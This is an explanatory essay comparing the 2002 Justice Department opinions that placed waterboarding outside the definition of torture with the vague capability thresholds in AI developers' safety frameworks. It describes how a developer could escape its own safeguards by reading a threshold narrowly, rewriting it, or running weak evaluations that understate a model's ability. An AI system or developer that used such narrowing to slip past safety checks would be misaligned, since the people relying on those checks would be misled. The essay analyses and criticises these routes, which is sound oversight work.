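# How government lawyers defined waterboarding as not torture, and what that implies for danger thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

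## How a definition decides whether a safeguard applies

Torture is a federal crime in the United States, but an act counts as torture only if the person committing it intends to cause "severe" pain or suffering. In 2002 lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions the executive branch treats as binding, interpreted "severe" so narrowly that waterboarding did not count as torture. In waterboarding, an interrogator straps a prisoner down, covers his face with a cloth and pours water over it, so that the prisoner feels he is drowning.

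Companies that build the most capable AI models now rely on similar definitions. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds. These are levels of a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. Several thresholds depend on phrases like "significantly help" or "dramatic acceleration", and the company that wrote the phrase also decides what it means.

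"Severe" and "significantly" are words of degree that set no measurable limit. They leave room for narrowing, which means reading or rewriting a definition to exclude a case it would plausibly cover. Unlike a criminal statute, a company's voluntary policy is written by the people it binds, and it binds them only loosely.

### The torture statute

Congress established the crime of torture in two sections of Title 18 of the US Code. Section 2340A makes it an offense to commit or attempt torture outside the United States, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, or by life imprisonment or death if the victim dies. Section 2340 defines torture, and an act that does not meet that definition is not torture under section 2340A.

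Under the official federal text on govinfo, a prosecutor must prove that the accused acted "under the color of law", meaning with official authority or the appearance of it, against someone in his custody or physical control. The prosecutor must also prove that the act was "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". Pain that comes with a lawful punishment does not count.

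Specific intent is a demanding requirement because the accused must have aimed at the forbidden result. For many other crimes, it is enough that he meant to do the act and knew what would probably follow. Nobody can observe an interrogator's aims directly, so courts and juries may infer them from the totality of the circumstances, as McIlroy (2016) explains in *Prosecuting Sexual Violence as Torture*. They may infer the severity of the pain in the same way.

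Congress did not define severe physical pain. It did define severe mental pain: "prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four causes, which OpenJurist's *18 USC 2340* sets out:

- inflicting severe physical pain or suffering on purpose, or threatening to;
- giving someone drugs that alter the mind, or using any other method "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality", or threatening to do either;
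- threatening imminent death;
- threatening that another person will imminently suffer death, severe physical pain, or such drugs and methods.

A mock execution clearly involves a threat of imminent death, which is one of the causes listed in the definition of severe mental pain. But it meets that definition only if the harm is also prolonged, and Congress did not specify a number of days or months. McIlroy names post-traumatic stress disorder and depression as typical examples of prolonged harm, with witnesses, experts and medical records as the proof. Most of that evidence exists only after the event, so a lawyer who advises an interrogator beforehand has to predict whether the harm will last. If the lawyer predicts a quick recovery, they will conclude that the act falls outside this part of the definition, however terrifying it is at the time.

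The list of causes is closed, so it leaves less room for interpretation than the word "severe" alone, but it still leaves some because its items use the words "severe", "profoundly" and "imminent".

### Why an OLC opinion protects officials

Courts make the final decision on what a statute means, but only when someone brings a case. An official who wants to know in advance whether a method is lawful asks a lawyer, and the hardest of those questions go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* describes the office's core function as providing "controlling advice" to executive officials, under authority that the Attorney General holds from the Judiciary Act of 1789 and delegates to OLC. The Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* quotes federal regulations that also give OLC the duty of advising the various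 agencies.

How far this advice binds anyone is less settled than the word "controlling" suggests. In *The Force and Effect of the Opinions of the Attorney General* (1974), OLC itself concluded that the Attorney General's opinions had only limited binding effect on other agencies, that the Attorney General had only informal means of making agencies comply, and that the President did not have to follow the opinions. Renan (2017), in *The Law Presidents Make*, argues that the familiar picture of OLC as a near-court issuing formal, binding opinions fits only a "brief heyday", and that much legal review in the executive branch is now informal and mixed with policymaking.

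But an agency planning something legally risky has its own reason to want a formal opinion. Garrison (2013), in *Attorney General and OLC Opinions*, points to earlier scholarship on the "immunization effect" of OLC's advice. OLC is part of the Justice Department, which brings federal prosecutions, so a prosecutor would have to charge an official for doing what the prosecutor's own department had called lawful. The official could reply that he relied on the advice in good faith, which weakens any claim that he meant to break the law. In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, Congress made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in the defense of an American interrogator.

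While an OLC opinion stands, it nearly settles the legal question for the people who act on it, although it does not amend the statute and OLC can withdraw it later. An opinion that narrows the definition of torture therefore narrows what the crime covers in practice, without a vote in Congress or a ruling from a judge.

### Thresholds in AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is essentially a set of if-then statements. If a model reaches a certain capability, then certain safeguards apply. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

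OpenAI's version shows the if-then structure most plainly. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Both the capability thresholds and the safeguard requirements therefore contain open-ended qualifiers.

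Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what Anthropic itself plans to do at each threshold from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry recommendations, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. An appendix still commits the company to delay in some situations that depend on what competitors are doing. Otherwise, Anthropic no longer has to stop when it crosses a threshold with safeguards that fall short of the industry recommendations.

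Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at Version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels". The company sets an alert threshold below each level to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. A model that has reached a level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release.

The wording of the thresholds matters most for the comparison with the torture statute. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the text of OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. The table gives one threshold from each company, with the open-ended qualifiers in italics.

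| Framework | Subject | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | The model can "*significantly* help individuals or groups with *basic* technical backgrounds" make and deploy weapons with "*serious* potential for *catastrophic* damages" |
| OpenAI, Version 2, April 2025, in AI Lab Watch | Cyberattacks, High level | The model removes bottlenecks, for instance by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against *reasonably* hardened targets" |
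| Google DeepMind, Version 3.1, April 2026 | Faster AI research | Use of the model has led to "AI progress *substantially* accelerating from historical rates" |

OpenAI's text may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it, though OpenAI still applied the framework's Critical threshold in September.

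Anthropic explains some of the italicized words. It gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of "basic". It uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk" rather than any statutory definition, though it acknowledges that laws such as California's SB 53 attach specific thresholds to the term. AI Lab Watch calls OpenAI's High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and objects to the word "automating", since a model might massively boost human hackers well before it automates their work. It also finds it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet OpenAI's biological threshold.

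Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "sufficient uplift" and on harm at "severe scale". Uplift is how much a model improves a person's or team's ability to do a task, compared with a stated baseline. Google DeepMind defines the baseline as a world without generative AI, but someone must still judge how much improvement is sufficient.

The company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and this formal decision is called a determination. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment. The officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which makes the role roughly a company's closest equivalent to the OLC. If the case for going ahead rests largely on other developers' models being just as dangerous, the board and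 a separate oversight trust must also approve it. Outside reviewers comment publicly on some reports, but the policy gives them no veto. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Frontier Risk's commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

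Companies sometimes find that their models have crossed a threshold, even when that finding is inconvenient. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic disclosed in a November stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A rule-out, which is a finding that a model has *not* crossed a threshold, can be harder to support. When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier research threshold, it added that confident rule-outs now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

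### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. The legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast, and anyone with a working radar gun can then tell whether a driver broke the limit. "Drive safely" is a standard, so whoever judges the driving later decides what was safe and can consider fog, traffic and worn tires.

A speed limit and a standard such as "drive safely" go wrong in different ways. The speed limit allows 64 in thick fog and forbids 70 on an empty road on a clear morning. The standard can get both cases right, provided the person applying it is competent and wants to get them right. If drivers grade their own driving, they will tend to stretch the meaning of "safely".

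An operational criterion is a condition stated so that different assessors with the same evidence would reach the same answer. A speed limit is one example, but the criterion doesn't have to include a number. A flat ban on pouring water over a prisoner's face would work equally well.

Most real definitions combine fixed rules with judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs", which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5". The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the policy ties to a doubling of the rate. Applying the second test takes judgment, because the doubling is partly relative to the pace Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and it must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable"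 to automation. Two assessors could agree on how fast AI is progressing and still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

The developers have a decent argument for standards. When Anthropic dropped prespecified tests from its policy in October 2024, it explained that such tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed frequently. This is a reasonable concern, since difficult AI benchmarks can become easy within a year. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges in the same policy, is that one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Its preferred long-term solution is for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments.

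### Three ways to escape a definition

Someone who wants to keep a case outside a definition can reinterpret a word, change the text, or present the facts differently.

An interpreter can narrow a rule without changing its text by choosing a demanding meaning for an open-ended qualifier. The Office of Legal Counsel did this in 2002 when it read "severe" physical pain to mean pain like that accompanying "serious physical injury, such as organ failure". An AI company could do the same with "significantly help", for example by counting only a model that guides a novice through every step of making a weapon and ignoring one that removes the hardest step.

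A company can rewrite the definitions in its own safety framework, whereas OLC cannot amend section 2340 because only Congress can. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the oversight trust. The changelog lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, including five in 2026, and some changed the thresholds for weapons and for automated research. A revision can let a company avoid a safeguard, but it can also tighten a threshold or clear up a real ambiguity. It counts as narrowing if the new text excludes a case that the old text would plausibly have covered.

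The last way is to describe the facts selectively, which leaves the definition itself unchanged. For AI models, the facts come largely from tests that the developer designs and runs, and a weak test makes a model look less capable than it is, even if nobody intends this. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but this kind of error can put a model on the wrong side of even a well-drafted threshold.

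Outsiders can spot a rewritten definition more easily than a narrow reading or a selective use of facts. Anthropic has to publish a rewrite and log the changes, so anyone can compare the versions. A narrow reading may be kept in a classified opinion or an internal memo. Selective facts are probably the hardest to spot, because a critic needs the underlying evidence as well as the conclusion. Better drafting doesn't prevent all three. Replacing "drive safely" with "65 miles an hour" settles what "safely" means, but the legislature can still raise the limit to 90, and the driver's speedometer can still read low.

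## The 2002 opinions that placed waterboarding outside the definition of torture

In April 2002 the CIA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) how far CIA interrogators could go under the torture statute. The request followed the arrest of Abu Zubaydah, according to *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010) by David Margolis, the Justice Department official who later reviewed the lawyers' conduct. The CIA described Abu Zubaydah as one of al Qaeda's highest-ranking members. It believed he was withholding information about planned attacks and wanted to put more pressure on him.

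The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) replied with two opinions, both dated August 1, 2002. The general one, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), went to Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel. The classified one, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), went to John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel. In it, the lawyers applied the general opinion's reading of the law to ten methods, including waterboarding. Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed both. His deputy John Yoo drafted most of the general opinion, according to the report of an internal ethics inquiry, the Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009). OLC withdrew the general opinion in 2004, after it leaked to the press.

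On July 24 and 26, before either opinion was final, OLC told the CIA orally that the methods would not violate the statute. The classified opinion later put that advice in writing. The lawyers finished their definition of torture knowing which methods the CIA wanted to use. The order of events doesn't prove that they worked backward from a conclusion, since lawyers often advise orally first.

### From "severe" pain to organ failure

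Congress did not define "severe", so the lawyers started with dictionaries, which gave meanings such as "hard to endure", "sharp", "distressing" and "extreme". They concluded that pain is severe if it is difficult to endure. This is an ordinary reading of the word, and it would include the pain of a badly broken leg.

Lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel then searched federal law for other uses of "severe pain" and found the phrase in statutes on health benefits. Those statutes define a medical emergency as a condition with acute symptoms "of sufficient severity (including severe pain)" that a sensible person with average medical knowledge could reasonably expect serious harm without immediate treatment. Congress listed three kinds of harm, and the office made each one more drastic when it restated the list.

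| Harm in the health-benefits statutes | Harm in the lawyers' restatement |
| --- | --- |
| Placing the person's health "in serious jeopardy" | "death" |
| "serious impairment to bodily functions" | "the permanent impairment of a significant body function" |
| "serious dysfunction of any bodily organ" | "organ failure" |

From this the lawyers concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

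The health-benefits statutes don't support that conclusion, even with the harsher wording, because they treat severe pain as a symptom that might reasonably send someone to the hospital. Congress did not say how much organ failure hurts, or that only pain that bad is severe. A man with crushing chest pain has an emergency under this definition even if his doctors then diagnose heartburn, because the test is what a sensible person could have feared. The lawyers instead used the grave injury that severe pain might signal to define how bad pain must be to count as severe.

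The new standard is also less exact than it sounds. Death and organ failure don't correspond to any particular level of pain, and kidneys can fail with little or no pain. If two doctors examined the same prisoner and disagreed about whether his pain was severe, they could not use the standard to settle the disagreement. In practice, it made readers think of catastrophic injuries, and almost any interrogation method looks mild by comparison.

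In early drafts, the ethics investigators argued that no authority allowed a lawyer to interpret a phrase by looking at an unrelated statute. Yoo and Bybee replied that the Supreme Court had done so in *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey*, which they had cited, and that a standard treatise approved of the practice. According to Margolis, the investigators accepted the technique in their final report but still called its use here unreasonable, because the health-benefits statutes had nothing to do with torture and did not define "severe pain". This narrower criticism is sound, because those statutes contain no scale of pain.

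A footnote in the general opinion mattered more for waterboarding than the phrase about organ failure. The statute covers severe physical "pain or suffering", and some experiences, such as suffocation, can cause great suffering without much pain. The lawyers acknowledged that the statute could be read to treat physical suffering as separate from pain, but they rejected that reading. They argued that Congress had defined mental "pain or suffering" as a single idea, that dictionaries define each word using the other, and that severe physical suffering without severe pain is hard to imagine. The first argument has some force, but their interpretation makes the words "or suffering" redundant in the physical half of the definition. Two pages later, they rejected a different reading because it would make some of the statute's words redundant.

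### Intent and lasting harm

The lawyers read "specifically intended" to mean that severe pain must be the interrogator's "precise objective". They borrowed a Supreme Court example in which a man robs a bank at gunpoint and waits for the police because he hopes to be treated for alcoholism in prison. He knows he is taking the money, but he does not intend to deprive the bank of it permanently. By the same logic, an interrogator who wants information does not specifically intend severe pain, even if he knows his methods will cause it.

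The lawyers wrote that an interrogator who knew his actions would cause severe pain lacked specific intent only "as a theoretical matter", and that a jury would in all likelihood convict him anyway. They said an honest belief that no severe pain would follow was a defense even if the belief was unreasonable, but that it would be hard to prove he held an unreasonable belief.

The reading had more effect on mental suffering, which requires "prolonged mental harm" from one of the four listed causes. The Office of Legal Counsel required an interrogator who threatened a prisoner with death to intend the lasting harm as well as the threat. On another view, he is guilty if he makes the threat deliberately and lasting harm results. Under the Office's reading, an interrogator could stage a mock execution that traumatized a prisoner for years and still be innocent of torture if he honestly expected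 the prisoner to recover quickly. The text gives this reading reasonable support, because Congress attached the intent requirement to severe mental suffering and defined that suffering as prolonged harm. But the reading makes guilt depend on what the interrogator expected. The lawyers explained that he could show good faith by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts or reviewing past experience.

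The lawyers narrowed "prolonged" more gradually. They took from dictionaries that the harm must last for some time but need not be permanent. They gave the example of post-traumatic stress disorder, which "can last months or even years". The opinion's opening summary applied that description to the harm the statute requires, "lasting for months or even years". The classified opinion then repeated it as something OLC had "previously concluded". The lawyers always presented the period as an example, so they never set a strict minimum. Still, six weeks of nightmares would count as prolonged under the dictionary meaning but might not under the summary.

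### The case for reserving torture for extreme acts

Yoo defended the definition in a 2005 article, conceding that it is narrow but saying that this "was Congress' choice" (quoted in Wallach 2007, *Drop by Drop*). His argument is worth taking seriously because Congress passed the torture statute to carry out the UN Convention Against Torture, which separates torture from "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". Governments must try to prevent both, but the treaty requires them to criminalize only torture. Some cruel acts must therefore fall short of torture under the statute.

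The lawyers found support for a high threshold in several sources. When the Reagan administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it described torture as inflicting "excruciating and agonizing" pain. In 1990 Mark Richard, a Justice Department official, told senators that torture stood "at the top of the pyramid of human rights misconduct" and gave examples such as needles under the fingernails. The lawyers' best precedent was *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered five methods that British forces had used together, including hooding, loud noise and forced standing against a wall. The court found that the methods caused "intense physical and mental suffering" and were inhuman, but did not amount to torture.

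This evidence shows that torture is distinct from lesser cruelty, but not that the line between them is near organ failure. Some of the same history suggests a lower threshold. The first Bush administration replaced "excruciating and agonizing" with "severe" after critics complained that Reagan's wording raised the threshold for torture. The lawyers dismissed the change as rhetorical, relying on an official's assurance that Reagan's version had meant nothing stricter. Britain had also proposed "extreme" instead of "severe" pain during the treaty negotiations, but the final text uses "severe".

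American judges had also applied similar language in civil suits by torture victims. In the 2002 case *Mehinovic v. Vuckovic*, a federal court in Georgia ruled that a Bosnian Serb soldier had tortured a prisoner named Hasan Subasic. The court based its finding of severe physical pain on a beating in which the soldier kicked the kneeling Subasic in the stomach. The lawyers wrote that if the court meant this beating alone was enough, they disagreed, because it was not severe enough under their interpretation of the criminal statute. They had a point that the beating should be considered in context, since Subasic had also suffered and witnessed much worse. But they discounted a judge's recent decision about how much pain is severe because it conflicted with their own definition.

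### Arguments that bypassed the definition

In the general opinion, the lawyers defined torture and also argued that the statute might not apply even to an interrogator who had plainly tortured someone.

They first argued that the President, as Commander in Chief, has complete authority over how to fight a war, including how to question captured enemies. Courts try to read a statute in a way that avoids constitutional problems, so the lawyers read the torture statute as not covering interrogations that the President orders. They added that if Congress had meant to cover those interrogations, the statute would be unconstitutional in those cases and the Justice Department could not enforce it. They did not discuss the leading case on the limits of presidential power, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court in 1952 rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills during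 the Korean War.

The lawyers then offered two ordinary criminal defenses. Necessity excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, and they wrote that any harm to a prisoner "would pale to insignificance" compared with an attack that could kill thousands. Self-defense normally applies against an attacker, but they extended it to harming a prisoner in a cell, arguing that he had helped create the danger by planning an attack.

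The treaty was an obstacle to the necessity defense because it provides that no exceptional circumstances, including war, can justify torture. The lawyers pointed out that Congress had left this provision out of the statute and inferred that Congress meant to permit the defense. Yet elsewhere in the opinion they had used the treaty to support a high bar for what counts as torture, arguing that Congress wanted its definition to follow the treaty closely.

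None of these arguments narrowed the meaning of a word in the statute. They would have covered thumbscrews as easily as waterboarding, and Congress could not have blocked them by replacing "severe" with a more precise term. OLC did not use them in the classified opinion, so the CIA's approval for waterboarding was based only on the definition of torture. According to the Office of Professional Responsibility, Gonzales told reporters in June 2004 that some of the discussion of presidential power was "irrelevant and unnecessary".

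### Waterboarding, element by element

The Office of Legal Counsel relied on the CIA's description of waterboarding. Interrogators would tie Abu Zubaydah to a sloping bench, usually with his feet raised, and keep a wet cloth over his nose and mouth for 20 to 40 seconds. They would then lift the cloth, let him take three or four breaths, and perhaps begin again. A session would probably last no more than 20 minutes, enough for roughly twenty rounds. The CIA also told the lawyers that it would not repeat the methods much, and that a medical expert would be there to stop the procedure if necessary.

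The lawyers tested this description against each part of the definition. Some of their conclusions depended on how narrowly they had defined a word, and others on what the CIA had told them.

| Element | Conclusion | Narrowed wording | Facts from the CIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe physical pain | No | None needed | The procedure causes no physical harm |
| Severe physical suffering | No | "Suffering" means the same as "pain", or else must be protracted | The procedure is brief and controlled |
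| Threat of imminent death | Yes | None | The prisoner cannot control the sensation of drowning |
| Prolonged mental harm | Not expected | "Prolonged" suggests months or years | Military trainees recovered, and relief is almost immediate |
| Specific intent | No | The interrogator must aim at prolonged harm itself | The CIA had consulted experts and assessed the prisoner |

The organ failure standard became the most notorious part of the opinions, but it had very little effect on their conclusion about physical pain. The CIA had said that waterboarding caused no physical *harm*, and the lawyers inferred that it caused no physical *pain*. This does not follow, since a slap can hurt without injuring anyone. But once the lawyers had accepted that there was no pain, it no longer mattered how much pain the statute required.

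The lawyers still had to address suffering, since a man who feels that he is drowning is obviously suffering, whether or not he is in pain. They cited their footnote, which treated pain and suffering as one concept, so a method that caused no pain could not cause suffering either. In case someone rejected the footnote, they added that waterboarding was "simply a controlled acute episode" and that suffering usually implies a longer period. Congress had required duration only for *mental* harm, but the lawyers added it to the physical part of the definition, where the word "prolonged" does not appear. This is the hardest step in the classified opinion to defend, and the lawyers needed either it or the footnote to approve waterboarding.

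On mental suffering, the lawyers concluded that waterboarding "constitutes a threat of imminent death", because a reasonable person in Abu Zubaydah's position would feel that he was drowning and would not know about the medical staff or the other precautions. Such a threat is one of the four causes of mental harm listed in the statute, but the statute also requires the harm to be prolonged. On that point the lawyers relied on the CIA, writing to the agency that "you do not anticipate" any such harm.

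A careful lawyer might have reached the same answer on this element without narrowing the definition. Congress had required the harm to be "prolonged", and if the CIA was right that prisoners recovered almost at once, the harm would not have lasted even a week. The conclusion was therefore only as reliable as the CIA's evidence. The lawyers limited their advice to the facts they had received and warned that it might not apply if those facts changed.

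The lawyers used the same evidence to decide the question of specific intent. The CIA had reviewed the literature, consulted psychologists and interrogation experts, and prepared a profile that described Abu Zubaydah as "remarkably resilient". The general opinion, signed on the same day, had recommended much the same steps as proof of good faith. The lawyers concluded that the interrogators honestly believed they would cause no lasting harm, and so could not intend it.

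### What military trainees could show

The CIA's evidence came mainly from SERE (Survival, Evasion, Resistance, Escape), a program in which the US military exposes its own personnel to harsh interrogation to teach them to resist it. One SERE official reported that only two of 10,000 students had dropped out after undergoing the techniques. Another official supplied Air Force figures for 1992 through 2001, when 4.3 percent of 26,829 students had contact with psychology services and 3.2 percent of that group left the program for psychological reasons. That comes to about 37 people, or 0.14 percent of all students.

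The official who supplied the Air Force figures had no experience with waterboarding, which, according to the CIA, only the Navy still used. Most of the evidence on waterboarding itself came from people involved in the training, who said they had seen or heard of no lasting problems. One of them had watched it ten to twelve times. The official who supplied the Air Force figures also acknowledged that nobody surveyed students after the course, and he based his confidence on debriefings and the small number of complaints. This evidence would not include a former student who had nightmares two years later and never reported them.

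Trainees also differ from prisoners in ways that affect the result. A trainee knows that the people pouring the water don't want to injure him and that the course will end. He can drop out, as some students did. Abu Zubaydah could not leave, and he had no reason to trust his captors. The CIA planned a phase of increased pressure lasting up to thirty days and proposed to keep him awake for up to eleven days at a time, whereas military training involved up to 48 hours without sleep.

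The lawyers found that waterboarding would be a threat of imminent death because Abu Zubaydah would not know about the precautions. They had recognized the most important difference between him and the trainees, who knew they were in training. Yet a few sentences later, they used the trainees' recovery to predict his. They never asked whether believing he was about to die might make him take longer to recover than the trainees did.

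The CIA reported that it had found no empirical data on the effects of the methods, except for sleep deprivation, but earlier research suggested that suffocation could do lasting damage. Wallach cites a 1997 study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, which found that patients with panic disorder were more likely than other psychiatric patients to have experienced traumatic suffocation, either by accident or under torture. One patient's captors had repeatedly put a wet bag over his head when he was 18, and his panic attacks began about two years later. The study found an association among people who were already patients, so it doesn't show how often waterboarding causes lasting harm, but it was closer to Abu Zubaydah's situation than a training course was.

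The CIA had evidence from the training that suggested waterboarding caused severe suffering. It told the lawyers that waterboarding was almost 100 percent effective in making trainees cooperate, and that other branches of the military had stopped using it because it worked too well. The trainees were service members practicing resistance, and they knew that nobody intended to drown them. If nearly all of them still gave in, the experience was presumably very hard to endure, which was the dictionary definition of "severe" that the lawyers used.

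### The prosecutions they left out

American courts and military tribunals had been punishing water torture for a century. Evan Wallach, a federal judge who teaches the law of war, collected the records. The closest cases follow.

| Proceeding | Conduct | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court-martial of Major Edwin Glenn, Philippines, 1902 | Using the "water cure" during the US occupation | One month's suspension from command and a $50 fine |
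| Military commission, Yokohama, 1946: Genji Mineno | Strapping prisoners of war to stretchers and pouring water into their noses, among other abuses | 20 years' hard labor |
| Military commission, Yokohama, 1947: Seitaro Hata, Yukio Asano and Takeo Kita | Similar treatment at the same camp | 15 to 25 years' hard labor |
| Military commission, Yokohama, 1947: Yagoheiji Iwata | Pouring seawater over a Dutch prisoner's cloth-covered mouth, along with beatings | 12 years' hard labor |
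| Military commission, Manila, 1947: Chinsaku Yuki | Pouring water over a Filipino lawyer's cloth-covered face until he passed out | Life imprisonment, for torture and murder |
| Federal trial, Texas, 1983: Sheriff James Parker | Pouring water over towels on prisoners' faces to get confessions | Ten years in prison |

Opinio Juris' *Everything Old Is New Again II* (2012) puts the number of officers convicted over the water cure in the Philippines at five, while Wallach reports one conviction. The trial of the Japanese general Shigeru Sawada is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because prosecutors did not charge him with torture. Captain Chase Nielsen, an American airman, testified that his captors had poured water over a towel on his face, but prosecutors used the testimony to show that the Japanese had obtained false confessions. A later case against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos,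 the former Philippine president, was a civil suit, although the federal court called the water cure "a form of torture".

The lawyers did not discuss any of these prosecutions in the body of either opinion. In JURIST's *Waterboarding Is Decidedly and Manifestly Torture* (2016), the law professor Jordan Paust counts at least 29 federal and state cases that recognized waterboarding or similar suffocation as torture, and faults the lawyers for citing none of them. Some cases may have been harder to find because the terminology had changed. *On "Waterboarding"* (Kanstroom, 2008) quotes the language columnist William Safire, who listed the older names as "water torture, water cure and water treatment". But the Justice Department itself had brought the Texas prosecution less than twenty years earlier.

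OLC had real grounds for distinguishing these cases, and a candid opinion would have explained them. None applied the torture statute, which nobody had yet used in a prosecution. The military commissions enforced the laws of war, and the Texas jury convicted the sheriff of violating prisoners' civil rights, so neither had to find "prolonged mental harm". Many of the defendants had also beaten or burned their victims. But the lawyers could hardly have said that only decisions under the statute mattered, because they had relied on foreign courts, civil suits and health-benefits law.

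The Manila case bears most directly on the reasoning in the 2002 opinions. Ramon Navarro, the Filipino lawyer, was the only witness to give direct evidence of Yuki's interrogation methods, and the prosecutor told the commission that the torture charge depended on his testimony. When asked whether the water treatment was painful, Navarro answered, "Not so painful, but one becomes unconscious. Like drowning in the water." The commission convicted Yuki of torture. The 2002 opinions held that there is no physical suffering without pain, and under that reading Navarro's answer would have helped the defense.

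## How the definition was replaced and the conclusion kept, 2004-2010

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gave up the organ-failure standard in June 2004, less than two years after Bybee signed the memo containing it. By August the office was approving waterboarding again. In December it published a much better definition of torture but kept its conclusion that waterboarding was not torture.

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who took over the office in October 2003, already distrusted its advice on interrogation. In March 2003 Yoo had written an opinion for the Defense Department that repeated nearly all of the general one. Goldsmith saw it as a "blank check" for new methods, according to the Office of Professional Responsibility, the Justice Department's ethics office. In December 2003 he told the Pentagon to stop relying on the March opinion. The *Washington Post* made the general opinion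 public on June 13, 2004, by posting it online. The White House asked Goldsmith whether he could reaffirm it. He told Attorney General John Ashcroft on June 15 that he could not, and submitted his resignation the next day.

Goldsmith left the classified opinion in place. On July 7 he wrote to the CIA that it could use nine of the ten methods in that opinion, subject to the same assumptions and limits. He held back the tenth, waterboarding, because a new report had raised doubts about how the CIA had carried it out. He could drop the other opinion and keep the classified one because the classified approvals had relied little on the organ-failure standard.

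### What the Inspector General found

The CIA's own Inspector General, John Helgerson, issued the report in May 2004. By then the CIA had waterboarded three men: Abu Zubaydah; Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had helped plan the September 11 attacks; and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, who had planned the bombing of the USS *Cole*. Helgerson's investigators watched 92 videotapes of Abu Zubaydah and compared the waterboarding they saw with what the CIA had told the lawyers.

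| Feature | Description in the classified opinion | Practice the Inspector General found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water | A damp cloth and small applications of water | Large volumes, poured continuously over the mouth and nose |
| Length of one application | 20 to 40 seconds | Under 10 seconds in most of Abu Zubaydah's |
| Repetition | Little, because the method would lose its effect | 83 taped applications to Abu Zubaydah; about 183 to Mohammed, in 15 sessions over 12 days |
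| Likeness to military training | Close enough to predict the effects | So different that the training was "almost irrelevant" |

Al-Nashiri received two applications in one session. Mohammed averaged about twelve per session, fewer than the twenty or so that the original description allowed. Most of Abu Zubaydah's applications were shorter than the lawyers had assumed. The interrogators departed from the description mainly in the total number of applications and the amount of water. When Mohammed learned to swallow the water, they cupped their hands around his mouth so that it pooled there. One of the psychologists running the program explained that the CIA's technique differed from the training version because it was "for real".

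A lawyer from the CIA general counsel's office had reviewed the tapes earlier and concluded that the interrogators had complied with the Justice Department's guidance. Helgerson's investigators watched the same tapes and concluded that the technique differed from the one the opinion described. Another CIA lawyer told them that the interrogators had overused the waterboard on Abu Zubaydah and "crossed the line".

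The tapes are also evidence of how well the precautions worked. At one point the interrogators concluded that Abu Zubaydah had stopped resisting and recommended ending the harsh methods. Officials at headquarters thought he was still holding back, and senior officials reportedly ordered more waterboarding over the interrogators' objections. Afterward, officers who had flown in to watch agreed that he was telling the truth.

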